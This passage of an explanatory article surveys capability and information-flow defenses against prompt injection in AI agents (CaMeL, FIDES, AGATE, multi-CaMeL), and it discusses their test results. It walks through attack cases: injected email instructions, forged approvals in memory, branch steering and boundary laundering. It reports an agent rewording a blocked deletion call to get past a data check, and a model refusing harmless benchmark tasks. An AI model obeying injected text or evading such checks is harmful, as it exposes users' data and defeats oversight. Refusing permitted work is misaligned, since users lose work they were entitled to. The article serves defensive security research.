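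Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still have other problems, including mistakes and excessive privileges. The rule is also broad, because it assigns properties to an agent for a whole session. An email assistant with all three properties needs approval to reply to a new contact even if the reply contains nothing private. To allow that reply without approval and still block the theft of reset emails, a system has to track the data in each message.

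### The confused deputy

Operating systems offered a precedent for more specific permissions. According to the book chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966. They were designing a system in which many people's programs shared one computer and had to be protected from each other. Each computation had a list of capabilities. A capability pointed to one object, such as a section of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read or change it.

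*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) uses an accident at the computing company Tymshare to explain why such a design might be necessary. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information.

The directory also held the company's billing records. One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging information then overwrote the billing records.

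The compiler and the permission check had both worked as designed. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to save the debugging output, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy for this reason.

Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone and have the user supply another for the output file. A capability both identifies a file and authorizes its use, so a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass to the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not help.

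An email assistant can become a confused deputy in a similar way. It reads the user's request and a stranger's message, then sends mail with the user's permissions no matter whose instructions it follows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. It advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for.

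A compiler can keep two capabilities separate because its programmer decides when it uses each one. A language model receives the request and the message in the same stream of text and can't separate them as reliably, so software outside the model has to separate them.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a system of this kind that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an assistant's work between a privileged model, which plans the task and never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model, which reads that content but can't call any tools.

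The capabilities in CaMeL are tags on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record where each value came from and who may read it. In Hardy's design, a program uses a capability to gain access to a file, whereas in CaMeL a separate program checks the tags and decides whether a tool may use the data.

Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates this with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

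1. The privileged model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that gets the latest email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, gets the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has to return its answer in the format of an email address, so it can't pass a paragraph of instructions to the rest of the system.
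4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the policy for the mail tool. It sends the message if the address is one the user already trusts. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The quarantined model may treat them as legitimate, but it has no mail tool. The interpreter follows a plan that the privileged model wrote before the quarantined model read the email, and the plan has no step for forwarding the mailbox.

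The attacker could instead write that Bob has a new address and give their own. This attack would succeed against Willison's original design, because the plan already includes sending a message to whatever address the quarantined model finds. In CaMeL, the quarantined model may also return the attacker's address, but the interpreter records that the address came from the email and stops at step 5 unless the user already trusts it.

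The interpreter would stop at the same point if Bob himself had written from a new address, because the policy doesn't detect whether an email is malicious. The user would then have to decide whether the address was really Bob's, so how well the defense works depends partly on the list of trusted addresses and on how carefully people answer such questions.

CaMeL's check is much narrower than permission to use a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. If the sandbox permits email, an attacker can still have the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and block another depending on where the data in each came from.

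### Labels that follow the data

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and it also predates language models. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied it to agents in FIDES, a system they developed at Microsoft. FIDES gives data a confidentiality label, which controls who may receive it, and an integrity label, which records whether its source is trustworthy.

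The labels have to survive when an agent combines data. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read item x. If an agent uses items x and y to write a summary, the people who may read the summary are those who may read both:

R(summary) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

For example, suppose only a user and a manager are allowed to read a set of project notes, while the user, the manager and a supplier are all allowed to read an email that the supplier sent. If the agent summarizes the notes and the email together, only the user and the manager are allowed to read the summary. The agent can't send it to the supplier, even though part of it came from the supplier's email.

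The summary's integrity is only as high as that of its least trustworthy source, so the supplier's email makes the whole summary untrusted. *SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that keep information between requests, states the general rule that combining data raises its confidentiality and lowers its integrity.

A policy then compares the labels with the action the agent is about to take. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes one such policy, which lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Suppose the company in the DNS example had labeled the credential file as readable only by its operations team. Anyone can read a public DNS record, so the policy would block the update.

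The runbook's description of the credential as a "deployment check" wouldn't matter, because the label comes from the file. Encoding the credential wouldn't help, as long as the system kept the label on the encoded version. But somebody still has to label the file correctly, and a company that doesn't know where its secrets are could leave the file unprotected.

Labels can quickly make an agent less useful. In a simple agent that reads everything into one context, a single untrusted email lowers the integrity of the whole context. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of recent emails to send to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send private mail to an attacker. Once the agent has read that email, the policy would forbid consequential actions such as emailing an outside address.

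FIDES reduces this problem by storing some tool results in variables. The planning model receives only the variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the planning model needs a detail from the contents, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format. FIDES hides data only when reading it would change the label on the context and restrict what the agent may do next.

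Some security rules depend on the order of events as well as the data. For example, a company might require approval from its incident response team before a computer is disconnected. CaMeL applies its policies when the agent calls each tool, so an agent could spend hours investigating an alert before the system detected that the approval was missing.

Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that examines the whole plan before the agent calls any tools. Their software, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a map of its possible steps, including both sides of every "if" statement. A model checker then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule, much as in the work on attack graphs. One rule for payments is:

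AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means that the rest of the rule must hold at every point on every path. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from a tainted source, which is one an attacker could have influenced. It contains no reference to prompt injection or any other kind of attack.

If the model checker finds a path that breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can revise the plan and submit it again. For instance, the planning model could add the missing approval before disconnecting the computer. CaMeLoT may reject safe plans that contain loops, because it doesn't count how many times a loop will run and considers repetitions that would never happen.

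## What capability-based defenses catch and miss

CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan, and any defense that limits an agent's actions risks doing the same. A fair test therefore counts both the attacks that succeed and the ordinary tasks that the agent fails to finish. Published tests of AGATE and CaMeL give some evidence on both, but the most impressive figures don't always measure protection.

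### AGATE's two checks

AGATE is a gate between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary software allows it, refuses it or holds it for approval, without using a language model. Zhang and colleagues designed AGATE to check who authorized an action and where its data came from.

The authorization check uses rules that the company writes outside the conversation. A rule can forbid a tool, allow it broadly, or allow it within limits, such as a maximum refund. If a person approves a single call, AGATE records the approval for that session and those exact parameters, so an agent that changes the recipient of an approved payment needs a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A sentence in a document claiming that the user has approved all refunds doesn't count as approval, because AGATE accepts approvals only from the software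 that runs the agent.

For the data check, AGATE stores fingerprints of short pieces of text that the agent has read. When a call would send data across a protected boundary, such as from the company's files to an outside server, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints. It then applies the company's policy for that source and destination. In the DNS example, it could match the credential to the file it came from. A call has to pass both checks.

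### What AGATE's results measure

The AGATE paper reports several kinds of result, and only some of them concern protection.

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 153 records of attack chains | How agents responded to attacks, including refusals |
| Matching replays for all 63 scenarios on two platforms | Whether stored events reproduce the live record |
| Calls to the targeted tool in 12 of 12 scenarios with logging and 2 of 12 with blocking | Possibly protection, but other conditions also differed |
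| Denials in 6 of 11 ordinary file tasks | Interference with legitimate work |

The replay result comes from 252 monitored runs, with each of the 63 scenarios run twice on each of two agent platforms. The team then rebuilt each scenario's record from its stored events and compared it with the original. Matching records are useful to someone investigating an incident, but the records of a successful attack would match just as well.

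The comparison of 12 scenarios comes closest to measuring protection. Agents used business tools for tasks such as refunds and mailbox maintenance. They called the targeted tool in all 12 scenarios when AGATE only logged its findings, and in two when it could block calls. One of those two was a legitimate message to the right person.

However, the instruction that fed each scenario's content into the agent's context reached the platform with logging but not the one with blocking. Some agents on the blocking platform may therefore never have encountered the attack, so the drop from 12 to 2 can't be used to estimate AGATE's effect.

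The other call that got through was a bypass. The agent had to clean up a mailbox and could permanently delete messages only with the user's standing permission. A file in its memory contained a forged permission. AGATE's data check refused one call, but the agent rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. A check that looks for copied text can miss the same request in different words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that translation could also defeat the check. Their design decodes formats such as Base64, but the reported results don't include that feature.

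In a refund scenario, AGATE refused a request based on a forged permission. The company's rules in that run granted no tools in advance, so any refund would have needed a real approval. The denial shows AGATE didn't accept the forged text as an approval, but this is a single case.

The team also varied how many tools the company allowed in advance across the 12 business scenarios. With 22 tools allowed, AGATE recorded 5 authorization denials and 23 data denials. With none allowed, it recorded 11 authorization denials and 8 data denials. AGATE relied more on the data check when permissions were broad, and the mailbox agent had bypassed that check. The denial counts don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented.

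A stricter data check risks blocking legitimate work. In 11 ordinary file tasks, AGATE issued eight denials across six tasks. Five occurred because the agent legitimately reused text it had read, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied a company rule. An agent that revises a report has to copy much of it, which text-matching software can flag as a leak. The study didn't measure how many of the six tasks failed as a result of the denials.

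Some false alarms are easy to fix. AGATE had been scanning the agent's descriptions of its commands as well as the commands themselves. Limiting the scan to text that a command would transmit eliminated four false denials.

Other rule-based monitors have similar problems. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), at least one of five general rules raised an alarm in 10 of 46 ordinary runs with office tools. Blocking every flagged run would have stopped about a fifth of this legitimate work.

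### CaMeL on AgentDojo

CaMeL, which keeps the planning model away from untrusted content and tags data with its source, has a longer test record, mostly from AgentDojo. That benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, and 629 attack cases that add malicious instructions to data the agent reads during these tasks.

In CaMeL's original evaluation, an undefended agent completed 84 percent of tasks, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL performed comparably on tasks and stopped nearly all the attacks.

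Later tests confirm the security but show a much larger drop in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, completed 59 in the same comparison, but at least 20 attacks got past it.

Much of the drop in task completion under CaMeL comes from its policies on where data may go. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks and found that, with Claude Opus 4.8, it completed 16 without those policies and 6 with them. The other three models showed similar drops. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, likewise found that the policies halved CaMeL's completion rate on banking tasks.

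Without the policies, an attacker could again redirect a message such as Bob's reminder. Users could let some tasks finish by approving blocked steps, but they would get more approval requests.

All three papers present competing systems, and CaMeL's performance depends on how a team sets it up. Its planning model writes a program before any tool returns a result, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this, so a test that didn't add it could make CaMeL look less capable than it is.

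AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, which can make a defense look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, based only on which versions had succeeded. They tested ten defenses on five models. PIGuard, a filter for malicious instructions, blocked every original attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28 percent of the rewritten attacks succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

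### Teams of agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it still holds when a coordinating agent delegates work to specialized agents that each run CaMeL.

It doesn't always hold. In their example, a user asks the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetches the applicants' records, which contain a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinating agent's planning model never reads the records, but its program puts the summary, including the hidden instruction, into the request it sends to a third agent. That agent's planning model treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it adds the email to its plan.

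Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the data's tags. They compared the two versions on a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, with the data policies turned off.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
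|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the version with CaMeL on each agent involved boundary laundering.

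Completion rates fell less for the strongest models. Fable 5's figures include many refusals of harmless tasks, perhaps because the model associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL reduced its completion rate only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent, and multi-CaMeL did not reduce it further. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect better models to perform better under CaMeL's restrictions, though the pattern has exceptions.

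The strongest models also benefited least from CaMeL in this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so adding CaMeL stopped no additional attacks and reduced the share of work the model completed by 13 percentage points. This result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested.

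Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose a company uses GPT-4.1 and one task in 1,000 contains an attack like those in the benchmark. In 100,000 tasks, running CaMeL on each agent would prevent about 36 successful attacks and leave about 40,000 more ordinary tasks unfinished, or roughly 1,100 for each attack prevented. That could be reasonable if an attack would empty a bank account and a person could finish the failed tasks, but it would be unreasonable for an agent that sorts newsletters.

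### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally checks the result of each step before choosing the next. CaMeL's planning model can't do this, because a web page on the screen may contain an attacker's text.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes branches in advance for the screens that might appear. A separate model examines the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and ordinary software follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

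On 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system retained up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the rate was 28 percent. A company could approach the higher figure only if it could safely make several attempts and reliably recognize a successful one.

An attacker can't add a new action to these plans but can influence which branch the agent follows. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but attacks still succeeded.

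Policies like CaMeL's for email are hard to apply to clicks, because a click may close a banner or delete a file depending on where it lands. Foerster and colleagues respond that their design still limits the damage to actions in the plan. An agent whose plan includes only browsing can't start emailing passwords. This protection is weaker when the plan already contains a payment or a deletion.

### Gaps in the tracking

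Garby and colleagues found two ways in which CaMeL can leak a secret without its tags registering the leak. In the first, the program reveals a secret by skipping a step. If a step that depends on a customer's balance changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the program skips the step because the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals the high balance. The program could then email an outsider only if the variable is unchanged, and an outsider who received the email could infer that the balance is high.

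The second leak comes from retries. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL may try again, and whether an attempt was blocked can depend on secret data. Each attempt may reveal only one yes-or-no answer, but enough attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Both leaks require a program with a suitable structure, which a planning model would have little reason to write for an ordinary request, but they are more serious for anyone who relies on CaMeL as a strict guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the first leak. It avoids the second because it doesn't retry failed programs. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its tracking rules correct with a computer proof checker. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks.

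### Harm within the limits

Correct tracking wouldn't prevent harm that the rules allow. The mailbox agent needed a deletion tool for its job, so removing the tool would also have prevented legitimate cleanup. That deletion was legitimate only if the user had authorized it.

Vague requests make this harder. A user might ask an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, which lets whoever edits the list choose the actions. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o mini, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 54 percent of such cases, compared with 17 percent when the user specified the action and its details. Progent and two other system-level defenses kept the rate at or below 11 percent for all kinds of request. For many vague requests, Progent and one of the others allowed only tools that read data. This restriction prevents attackers from tricking the agent into making a payment, but also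 stops it from paying a legitimate bill on the list.

A malicious email can lead CaMeL's quarantined model to return a false summary. If the user asked for a summary, the plan will display it without breaking any rule. CaMeL's tags could let an application warn the user that the summary came from an untrusted source, but they can't establish whether it is true.

**Corrupted model weights.** CaMeL assumes that its planning model won't write a harmful plan. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in that model could make it write one without sending any malicious text. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that policies on tool calls can still block some unsafe behavior when the plan is corrupt. That seems right for actions the policies forbid, but the plan could still cause harm through actions they permit. Zhang and colleagues did corrupt the model in their SynChain experiments, where they tested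 prompt-based protection, skill vetting and auditing, but not a capability limit.

Capability-based defenses can miss attacks when permissions are too broad. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and mistakes can be subtle. For example, one of AGATE's rules can approve a message with several recipients even if only one of them is on the permitted list. An attacker could exploit this by adding an address to a legitimate message. Khoo and colleagues, who developed the Singapore framework for analyzing agents by capability, expect significant risk to remain even after a company installs several controls.

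A defense that asks people to approve every doubtful step may teach them to click "yes" without reading. Willison notes that CaMeL's creators acknowledge this problem, and he mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Willison hopes that good default policies and a clear interface will reduce the burden. AGATE limits the damage from a careless approval by tying it to one exact request, but that request may still be harmful.

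Defenders of these restrictions argue that the security they provide is worth some loss of usefulness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, describes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks and calls this a valuable trade-off. The argument is strongest for an agent with a narrow job, such as a support agent, which loses little if it can't run code. A general assistant would lose much of its purpose under the same restriction.

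### Eight threats compared

The table compares how attack lists and capability limits handle eight threats. A judgment is an inference from how a defense works, not a result of testing it directly against that threat.

| Threat | Does an attack list name it? | Would a capability limit stop it? | Evidence on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential sent through DNS | Yes, by its result: Sensitive Information Disclosure | Yes, if the policy covers the file and the system recognizes the data | Judgment from AGATE's design |
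| False approval record | Partly: Memory and Context Poisoning | Yes, if only approvals from outside the model count | One AGATE denial, but also one bypass |
| Poisoned memory that acts weeks later | Yes: memory poisoning in ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list | Partly, through review of stored notes or limits on the later action | Judgment, with no test over weeks |
| Overreach with no attacker | Yes: Rogue Agents and Excessive Agency | Partly, if the action is outside the agent's permissions | Judgment |
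| Misinformation | Yes: Misinformation | No, if the harm comes from text the user reads | Judgment |
| Backdoored model | Yes: Data and Model Poisoning | Partly, because the model can still misuse permitted actions | Judgment |
| Harmful request divided across accounts | Not as a separate OWASP entry | Mostly no, because each account can stay within its limits | Judgment |
| Runaway cost | Yes: Unbounded Consumption | Yes, if one budget covers all sessions and accounts | Judgment |

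The false approval record is the clearest reason to move a decision outside the model. When the agent was asked to check its own records, APEX still succeeded in 59 percent of attempts. A gate that does not accept written claims of approval blocks the attacker's main method, unless the company has already given the agent broad permission for the action.

AGATE can guard against poisoned memory by holding changes to protected memory files as drafts until an operator reviews them. A careful reviewer might have rejected the false refund rule in Chu's example before it could do harm. This works only for changes made with the file-editing tools that AGATE monitors, so changes made to the same files with a shell command would need another control.

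Budgets have a similar gap. AGATE can cap the total spent under one grant, but separate grants don't share a cap. An agent with ten $500 grants could spend $5,000 without exceeding any of them. A company that wants to prevent runaway costs therefore needs a limit on total spending, including the cost of running the model.

A harmful request split across accounts is hard for both approaches to stop. If each account asks only for harmless-looking text, there may be no tool call to restrict. Monitoring across accounts helps mainly when the provider can link them. Capability limits help more if the final step needs a scarce permission, such as access to a particular company's network.

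### Using limits and lists together

OWASP's entries name most of these threats, while capability limits would fully stop only three, and only under certain conditions. But naming a threat doesn't stop it, and capability limits can work even when nobody has recognized the attack. It makes the most sense to use capability limits to bound the damage and attack lists to generate tests of those limits.

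The first step for the support agent that reads customers' tickets would be to restrict each lookup to the customer who sent the ticket. The company could then use the lists to choose attacks to test, such as hidden text, encoded instructions, a poisoned note and a false approval. Each test would check whether another customer's record left the system, regardless of the attack's category. The company should also run ordinary tickets through the same setup and count how many the agent can no longer answer.

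Tests of a defense should use known attacks only as a starting point. In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues began with published attacks and had a language model revise them to get past each defense. On an undefended GPT-4o mini agent, their attacks succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method given the same number of attempts. A company that tested only the published wording could badly underestimate its risk.

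When a test gets past a limit, the company can often fix the limit instead of adding another filter. After the mailbox bypass, for example, it could require real approval for every permanent deletion, or move messages to a recoverable folder first. Either change would also help if the agent misunderstood which messages the user wanted to keep.

The strictest limits belong on actions that are harmful or hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and the release of private data. Applying them to every step would prevent many ordinary tasks from being completed, as the CaMeL tests show, and would produce more approval requests than people are likely to read. Filters can still reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits. Misinformation needs separate checks on whether the text is true.
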